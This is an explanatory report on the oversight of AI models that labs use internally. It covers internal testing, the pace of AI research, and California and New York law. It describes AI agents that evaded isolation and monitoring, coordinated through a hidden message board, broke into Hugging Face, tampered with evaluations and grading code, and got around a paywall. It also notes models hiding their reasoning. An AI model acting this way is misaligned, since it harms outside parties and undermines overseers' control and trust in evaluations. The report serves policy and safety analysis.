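# Oversight of AI Models Used Inside Labs to Speed Up AI Research

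## What is internal use of an AI model?

Internal use of an AI model means that a developer uses its own model for work inside the company, whether or not outsiders can use it too. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use them to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, often before the public has access. AI models get most of their scrutiny at public release, which here means making the model available to anyone outside the company, even if only to a few partner firms. Mostly since 2025, researchers and lawmakers have examined whether internal use escapes that scrutiny.

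A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, over a long computation. Along the way they save copies of the model, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). AI research automation means using AI models to do the coding, experiments and analysis that produce better AI models. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.

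Researchers disagree about how broadly to define internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines "internal deployment", the usual term in the literature, as making a system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same definition. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) rejects exclusivity as the test. Under that test, internal use ends on launch day, even though the same engineers keep running the same model on the same computers. The paper instead defines internal use by task, and includes any model whose work shapes the developer's research, development or core infrastructure. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) keeps the exclusivity requirement but covers work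 for any department, such as human resources or legal.

For oversight, it makes sense for the definition of internal use to include models that have also been released. A released model with permission to start training runs can do the same damage inside the company as an unreleased one. Secrecy adds a separate problem because outsiders cannot judge how capable an unreleased model is or how bad its theft would be. Charnock and colleagues classify this problem under "unreleased models".

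### Developing, testing and relying on a model

Developing a model means changing it by training it on more data or shaping its behavior. Testing means finding out what it can do and how it behaves. Relying on a model means wanting its output for its own sake. What happens to the output roughly distinguishes testing from reliance. An evaluator who scores a model's code and throws it away is testing the model, while an engineer who merges the code into the company's software is relying on it.

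A single session can combine testing, work and development. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November announcement of its newest models, says they helped engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations" during prerelease testing. Those migrations were work even though they took place during a testing period. Such use can also contribute to development, because engineers who see a model misbehave on a real job can change how they train the next checkpoint.

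Kwon and Casper think the line between research and deployment is more blurred inside a company than outside it. Customers want a stable product, so companies release public models in versions, but nothing forces them to do this with internal models. After testers have finished, engineers may train an internal model further on the company's own code, connect it to other systems, or split it into several variants. The company can also come to depend on an experimental model every day without a clear moment of deployment. This makes laws hard to draft, because a model that speeds up work on its successor is labeled research but functions as part of the company's operations. A broad exemption for research would give developers a loophole, while a narrow one would burden ordinary experiments with paperwork.

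### One model from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic describes it in a *System Card* (2026), the safety report that developers usually publish with a new model. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on web text, other datasets and material generated by other models, then trained it further to behave as an assistant. Its staff saved snapshots of the model during training. They also kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which lets testers measure abilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

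With earlier models, Anthropic had let staff start using a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Early signs of unusual ability made the company more careful this time. For 24 hours it kept the first usable version away from its internal coding agents (programs in which a model carries out long tasks by itself) and gave access only to a small group. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, including a replay of a week of real requests from Anthropic's engineers. The specialists found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. After research leaders reviewed the recommendation, general internal use began on February 24, 2026.

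Anthropic later wrote that the check missed the most concerning behaviors, which came to light only through monitored internal use afterwards. It explained that automated testers struggle to simulate very long working sessions, that the worst behaviors are rare, that a small test group cannot supply the variety of real work, and that a 24-hour limit draws attention to blatant failures. For a time, then, internal use was the real test, and it ran on the company's live systems.

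Outside groups, including government organizations, also tested the model, and some outside pilot users received early versions. On April 7, six weeks after general internal use began, Anthropic published the card and announced access for a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity only. Anthropic held the model back from general sale largely because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said its safety framework had not required this. The company had never before published a card for a model without putting the model on general sale.

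### What release sets off

When a developer publishes a report on a model, other people can find mistakes in the report. Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview system card a day after it appeared, including its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research. A system card is the developer's own account, but it is a fixed text that outsiders can hold the company to. When a model is used only internally, there is no launch to prompt the developer to write one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) each have a section on internal deployment, which was not customary before. But readers see those sections only at release, after the internal use before launch is over.

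Outside testing also tends to be timed to a model's public launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior in models, contributed to the GPT-6 Astra card. Nothing technical stops such groups from examining a model months earlier, or from examining the controls around it. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. But he did so with Anthropic's permission, and outside testing is a weaker check on internal use when it depends on the company's invitation.

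The developer then releases the model to users, sometimes in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch announcement described a rollout to a limited set of organizations first and to paying customers over the following days. Customers try things that no tester thought of, and they complain in public. Internal models have users too, but when Anthropic's staff found problems with Mythos Preview, they reported them to their employer.

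Independent researchers, journalists and competitors can examine a model once it is released, but they cannot examine one they have no access to, and they may not know that it exists. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Two days later, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the system card at length. One section, headed "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2", took issue with Anthropic over the threat model that covers the dangers of automated research, which internal use makes possible. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reported on a consumer technology site that it was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Competitors also run their own tests. Anthropic noted in the 5.1 card that some of its figures for other developers' models came from evaluations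 it had run itself.

Liability is less clear. US courts can hold those who sell or distribute a defective product responsible even without proof of carelessness, though it is unsettled whether software counts as a product. Paying customers can also sue under their contracts. A company that keeps a model to itself has sold nothing, but someone the model harms, for example through an attack that starts on the company's computers, could still sue for negligence. They would have to learn which model was responsible, and the company holds that evidence.

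Kwon and Casper make the strong claim that internal deployment produces no outside signals and that information leaves only when the company chooses. The Mythos Preview case supports the second part of this claim. Outsiders know about the 24-hour review and its failure because Anthropic chose to publish an account of them. Kwon and Casper also argue that internal use matters even if every released model is safe, because it comes before release, and decisions that nobody outside can examine determine which models the public gets later and how soon.

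### How internal versions differ from public ones

The model inside may also differ from the one that outsiders eventually test. Kwon and Casper describe these contrasts:

| | Public version | Internal version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | Training and filters block many of them | A "helpful-only" version may comply with anything |
| Code and computers | Cannot run code on the developer's own servers | May read private code, write experimental code and launch training runs |
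| Settings | Customers work through a metered, logged interface | Staff may rewrite the model's standing instructions and change its tools |
| Other AI systems | Limited permissions | May call on other systems with little human supervision |
| Data | Little access to sensitive company data | May analyze detailed records of user behavior |

Developers have ordinary reasons to give internal models fewer restrictions and more access. The users are employees rather than strangers, and a research assistant that cannot access the code or the computing cluster is not much use. Stix and colleagues add that safeguards often make a model somewhat less capable, so a company has a motive to loosen them where only its own staff will notice. This freedom also lets an employee with the right permissions cause harm with a system, either deliberately or through badly written instructions.

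It is hard to know how often developers grant all of these permissions at once. Stix and colleagues called their discussion speculative and found no public evidence of what internal systems could access. The Mythos Preview card has since provided some evidence for one company. Early versions of the model worked in long sessions on networked computers, with access to internal tools. Kwon and Casper mostly write "may" and "can", so their table is best read as a list of possible differences.

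Even so, the possibility limits what a release test can prove. A clean result for a public chatbot is weak evidence about how the same weights would behave with fewer refusals and control of a computing cluster. Configurations can differ even without secrecy. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable carries extra safeguards for general customers, while vetted organizations can get Mythos with some of those safeguards relaxed. A test result therefore means little unless we know which configuration the testers had and with what tools. Kwon and Casper argue that once a system can call other systems, edit the code they depend on and start training runs that change later models, no single checkpoint, whether a filter, a review of outputs or a periodic audit, captures the combined risk.

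### The first warnings

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, was an early statement of the problem. Safety policies at the time centered on testing before public release. METR compared this with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which work because the main danger is to the person who buys the product. A powerful AI model can also endanger people who never use it. Testing just before release would come too late if thieves had already stolen the weights, if employees had misused the model for ideological or practical reasons, or if the model had pursued unintended goals by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's control.

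METR argued from logic and cited no incident in support. Its point about theft applies as soon as the weights exist, even if nobody uses them, so that risk comes more from having a model than from using it. The risks of misuse and misbehavior depend on what the company lets people and models do. METR still considered testing before release necessary, but it asked developers to add earlier tests, at the latest before widespread internal use. It also asked for stronger security and monitoring, more disclosure about models not yet public, and better protection for whistleblowers. It acknowledged that disclosure can sometimes weaken security. Anthropic's 24-hour review, its first of this kind, came thirteen months later.

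Stix and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, followed in April 2025 with a much longer treatment that added an economic argument. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest labor, so a model that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than on sale. Each improved model can also help build the next, so a small lead could grow. They expected some developers to respond by releasing fewer models. They had little evidence, as they acknowledged, that companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them. The clearest example was GPT-4, which OpenAI had internally for six months before its public release in 2023. The expected drop in releases has not happened across the industry, and Anthropic and OpenAI both released new top models in November 2026. Mythos Preview is a partial exception, but the company's stated reason for limiting its release was danger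 to others' software, not competitive advantage.

### Why government agencies are a useful comparison

US administrative law has dealt with a similar problem since 1946. Before a government agency such as the Environmental Protection Agency adopts a rule (a statement of law or policy for the future), it generally has to publish the proposed rule and consider the public's comments. This procedure is called notice and comment. Congress exempted matters it regarded as an agency's internal business. Agencies made the first decision about what was internal, and some of what they classified that way affected people outside the agency.

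## How do labs use unreleased models, and what has gone wrong?

The comparison with government agencies matters only if AI companies use their own models heavily and some of that use can hurt outsiders. Before 2026, there was little public evidence on either point. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published figures on how much of their research AI does, and OpenAI has published a detailed account of how its models broke into another company's systems in July.

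### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude, its family of models, wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to the news site Infobae. That figure doesn't show who decided what to build. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overstate Claude's role, but a constant bias would not explain so steep a rise.

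Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code each engineer merged into the company's software stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting lines for an engineer to copy and paste, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because counting lines measures quantity, not quality. The securities filing gives a multiple of over 45 for the third quarter. Unless the two figures measure different things, code volume grew more than fivefold in three months, which is far beyond any estimate of how much research sped up.

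OpenAI measures its models' work in tasks as well as code. In a September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company claimed its agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers did.

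OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title, estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours. Results varied a lot by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks involving the code that serves models to users. The 46% covers only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not all research at OpenAI, and it could fall if researchers started handing over harder tasks.

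Both companies took their own measurements, and both benefit from looking advanced, although false statements in a securities filing carry legal penalties. The headline figures also combine released and unreleased models.

### An outside estimate of the speedup

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

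METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure from the research group Epoch AI that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

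The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make later growth look faster, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A real speedup seems likely, but the benchmark data alone are not enough to establish whether progress doubled.

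The share of the speedup that came from AI is even harder to estimate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and that one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

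If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment.) A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the developer uses that power. If only efficiency improves faster, it has to improve at more than twice its old rate to double the pace of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, since some of the speedup may come from other sources. Finding efficiency gains takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labor × experiment compute). With compute held fixed, discovering things two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine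 times the labor. Cotra then allows for the easiest ideas running out and estimates that it takes roughly ten times the labor.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar estimate in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. On average, they said Anthropic's best internal model made them work about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The polls' agreement with Cotra's figure is only mildly reassuring, because Cotra also considers substantially higher or lower values plausible.

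Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact nonpublic information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible commercial concern, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgment.

METR's access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described a significant speedup from AI, but less than a doubling. In the private version, Brinsa reports, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. These figures matter because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress.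 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public statement may have been accurate, but people who read only that version would have thought Anthropic was further from a doubling than its own staff did.

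### The gap between internal and public models

METR's chart of index scores includes models that Anthropic never released, placing each at the date when most of the company's employees could use it. In *If it's not safe for the public*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Brinton calculated the daily gap between the internal and public models. From late February, when an early version of Mythos Preview entered general use inside Anthropic, to late September, the internal models were about 5 index points ahead on average. Other ways of counting gave 4.5 and 5.4, with the higher figure accounting for a period when Anthropic had rolled back its public model Fable.

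This is one blogger's reading of one company's chart. We cannot convert index points into months without knowing how fast scores were rising at the time. The period also begins just as an unusually strong model arrives, which pushes the average up. The reading still gives a rough estimate of something that was mostly guesswork when Stix and colleagues wrote about it in 2025.

The gap affects what outsiders can learn about the pace of AI progress. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change. The internal models make a lasting acceleration look more likely. Including the newest of them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

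In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the capability gap between internal and public models to grow. When progress speeds up, the same delay before release produces a larger gap. The delay could also lengthen. A public release requires safeguards, user interfaces, agreements with cloud companies, legal review, and training for jobs, such as designing slides, that do little for AI research. If new models begin to replace office workers, each release could provoke the public or the government, while internal use attracts less attention. A leading company might also expect to earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models.

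If progress does speed up, Patel's point about the same delay follows from simple arithmetic. Patel's other points are guesses about what companies will do. Companies have a strong reason to keep releasing models, because the revenue pays for computing power, and both companies were still releasing them in November. Patel wants the law to make companies release a model before using it to build its successor, and so has a reason to emphasize the trend.

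Safety concerns could widen the gap too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates over whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. The sources said that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it.

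The sources are anonymous, and "many" is not a specific number. There is better evidence that the internal models are very capable. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. If the employees are right and the companies respond by holding models back, outsiders will never get to test the models that most worry their builders.

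### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, each with its own task, and most were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. They got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the activity.

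The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published with it in August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 12–13 | Agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal server | OpenAI describes no detection at this point |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access |
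| June 26–27 | Agents took administrator control of the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found the message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 4–7 | The agents' activity crashed the server | Responders discovered the takeover, shut the server down and revoked the agents' access. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or see its significance. Testing resumed on July 7 |
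| July 8–13 | Agents set up a new message board, got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI had not detected the break-in |
| July 16 | Agents were by now trying to get into OpenAI's own research computers | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it |
| July 19 | Agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
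| July 20 | | OpenAI connected the activity to the Hugging Face attack and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI had warning signs almost eight weeks before it understood what was happening. On June 27 its responders knew that agents were using a message board, but about a week later the leaders handling the server takeover still did not know. The company acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Better detection tools would have helped, but staff also failed to pass on what they had already seen.

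Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted responsibility several days after the announcement. Hugging Face could detect the intrusion because it happened on Hugging Face's servers. No outsider could have noticed the message board in May or the server takeover in June.

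The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. The break-in did not affect OpenAI's customers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". California and others have since sued OpenAI over the break-in.

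The July 19 events drew less public attention, but they bear more directly on AI research. According to OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. Developers rely on evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to use, and a good result is weak evidence of safety if the model can change the evaluation.

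OpenAI let outsiders study the agents' behavior. Two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and found that roughly 700 agents had taken part in the attack, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

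The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they had read online that the grader also checked how a model found its answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

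The break-in happened during testing, not ordinary research use. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behavior as unsafe. The case is therefore weak evidence about how a monitored model behaves while helping an engineer write training code. But in May, agents in ordinary training runs had already looked for ways around their restrictions because they could not get the files they needed, in one case for a spreadsheet task and in another for a task involving proteins. A rule requiring tests before public release would not have applied to the research model, since OpenAI did not plan to release it.

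### Missing safeguards and other incidents

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that missing safeguards are a wider problem. Chan said that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan called this "potentially a factor" in recent incidents but didn't name any. The two recently wrote a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, so they are better placed than most outsiders to know, but they gave reporters no data on how often safeguards are missing.

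The companies' own disclosures show that some models were tested without safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said in July that Claude models had hacked three companies during testing while running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions. On July 20, OpenAI said that in another incident a pre-release model had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, which led the company to pause the model. In September it disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

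Turning off safeguards can be reasonable in a test, but the test environment then has to prevent what the safeguards would have prevented, and in these cases it failed to.

Monitoring is not a complete safeguard. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood spent three weeks probing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the system as it was on and before July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this. Chan also told reporters that the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable".

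There is less evidence from everyday work. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic confirmed that Claude got around a paywall to collect Georgia vote counts during an internal statistics project, although nobody had asked it to. Anthropic says the data were totals and that Claude did not access individual voters' records or any registration system. The harm was minor, but the incident illustrates the risk of ordinary internal use better than the Hugging Face break-in does, because Claude was doing a job for the company.

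### Risks that remain arguments

Drawing on the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents might take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The break-in shows that agents can cooperate on an attack nobody ordered, but the forecast also depends on capabilities continuing to rise quickly and defenses failing to keep up, neither of which is certain.

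Theft of unreleased models is an older worry, and METR cited it in 2025 as one reason to test models well before release. A thief might get abilities that no public model has, possibly without any of the safeguards that developers add before launch. By the companies' accounts, none of the incidents above involved stolen weights. But on July 19, OpenAI's agents reached passwords and keys for its cloud systems, which suggests that its research network was easier to get into than the company had assumed. OpenAI has since tightened access to its weights.

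A model could also pass flaws to its successor. Patel imagines agents that corrupt the training data for the next model, or leave hidden weaknesses in the environments meant to contain it. No lab has reported this, but OpenAI had a milder problem, in which agents' way around their restrictions unintentionally affected what its research model learned. The company trained that model during the weeks when agents had the message board and unauthorized internet access, and it found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems became more common during one of the training runs. Training then rewarded some of that cheating, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to do the same in July.

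The concentration of power in one company is the most speculative of these risks. The concern is that the growing lead Stix and colleagues described could leave one lab with abilities that no government or rival can match. METR's assessment supports the first step of this argument, since AI probably is speeding up research at Anthropic, and Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But the best evidence covers a single company, and OpenAI also reports rapid gains. If several labs speed up together, none of them would gain a decisive lead.

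### The case that internal use is safer

Internal use has protections that public use lacks. The company knows who its users are and can discipline them. It can log what they do, restrict which systems a model can reach, and shut a model down without breaking a contract with customers. Much of the work is routine coding, and people still make the important decisions. OpenAI wrote in its September post that people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

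Limiting access to a small group of vetted employees is a good way to reduce the risk that strangers will misuse a model. Many public safeguards are meant to stop customers from getting help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and vetted employees are much less likely to ask for it. Requiring every filter on a public chatbot for an engineer fixing a bug would make little sense.

It protects less well against a model doing something no user asked for. No employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI restricted the agents' access, but the restrictions failed, and when staff saw warning signs in June, they let the test continue.

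Using models for routine coding can also be risky. A model that writes more than 90% of a company's code probably writes parts of the software that trains and monitors other models. Engineers can read only a limited amount of code, so if the volume per engineer has grown as much as Anthropic reports, either people are reviewing each change less carefully or AI models are doing much of the reviewing.

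## Which laws reach internal use?

California's SB 53 is the only US or EU law written for frontier models that explicitly mentions internal use and is already in force. New York's RAISE Act also mentions it but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act may cover internal use, depending on how courts read several clauses. Congress has passed no law on the subject.

Each law has triggers, the events or properties that make its duties apply. The wording of these triggers matters because a law can mention internal use and still make release the trigger for its strongest duty.

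### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (full text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates, is a "large" developer with extra duties. Neither test depends on release, so a company comes under the law once it starts a big enough training run, even if it never sells the model.

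The main public duty in SB 53 depends on whether a model has been released. The law defines "deploy" as letting a third party use, modify or copy a model, or combine it with other software. Employees are not third parties, so internal use is not deployment. Giving an outside group access mainly to develop or evaluate the model is not deployment either. Giving a few partner firms access does count if they use the model for their own work. Anthropic's April launch of Mythos Preview to selected partners was therefore probably a deployment, although the company did not put the model on general sale.

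A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, covering, among other things, the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers do not have to publish such a report when they start using a model internally.

SB 53 deals with internal use mainly through the safety framework that every large developer must publish. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, three of which directly concern internal use. The company must explain how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively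 internally".

SB 53's review clause requires a company to describe its approach and then follow that description, but it does not itself require a test before internal use. If a company's framework promises a review before any employee uses a new model, the company breaks the law by skipping it. But if the framework promises a review only after two months of use, the company might comply by waiting two months. SB 53 also does not define "extensively", so the company initially decides whether its own use is extensive.

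"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it, so a disaster that began inside the company would qualify.

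Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The law allows a summary every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing, which gives developers more freedom than the quarterly summaries Kwon and Casper describe. The developer does not need the office's approval for its schedule. If a company chose to report twice a year, the state would have to argue that this was unreasonable in order to object.

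The public will not see the internal-use summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law and limits access to officials with a specific need to know. Starting in January 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymized information about safety incidents, but it does not have to publish anything about the summaries. Another clause lets officials pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. That clause does not mention the summaries, so it is unclear whether the office may share them.

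### Incidents and whistleblowers in California

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts only if it leads to death, bodily injury, or catastrophic harm. Under the law, a company would not have to report the theft of even the world's most capable unreleased model until the theft caused such harm.

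Even if nobody is injured, a developer must report a model that deceives it in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behavior. This rule is the most likely ground on which the Hugging Face break-in would have been reportable, since the break-in injured nobody and there is no public sign of damage near $1 billion. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive the company, so the exception for tests might not apply. But the company could argue that getting around a restriction isn't deception.

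The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the minimum revenue that makes a developer "large". Only the state attorney general can sue for it, and may struggle to find out about a violation because most of what the state learns about internal use comes from the company.

Employees are the main independent source of information about internal use. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own supervisor, or a colleague with power to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it.

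SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties may be the first to see an internal model do something strange, because thousands of engineers use it and few of them work on safety. That engineer has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

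### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment, S 8828, on March 27, 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, the amendment brought the law closer to California's, applied it to fewer developers, reduced the penalties and delayed enforcement to January 1, 2027. New York developers have no obligations under the law until then. *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Fisher Phillips, gives the same date.

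Kwon and Casper compared the two states' laws clause by clause in January 2026 and found nearly identical provisions on internal use. New York also defines "deploy" as giving a third party access, leaves "extensively" undefined, and requires confidential summaries of internal-use risk assessments. They wrote two months before the governor signed the amendment, so some details of the final law may differ.

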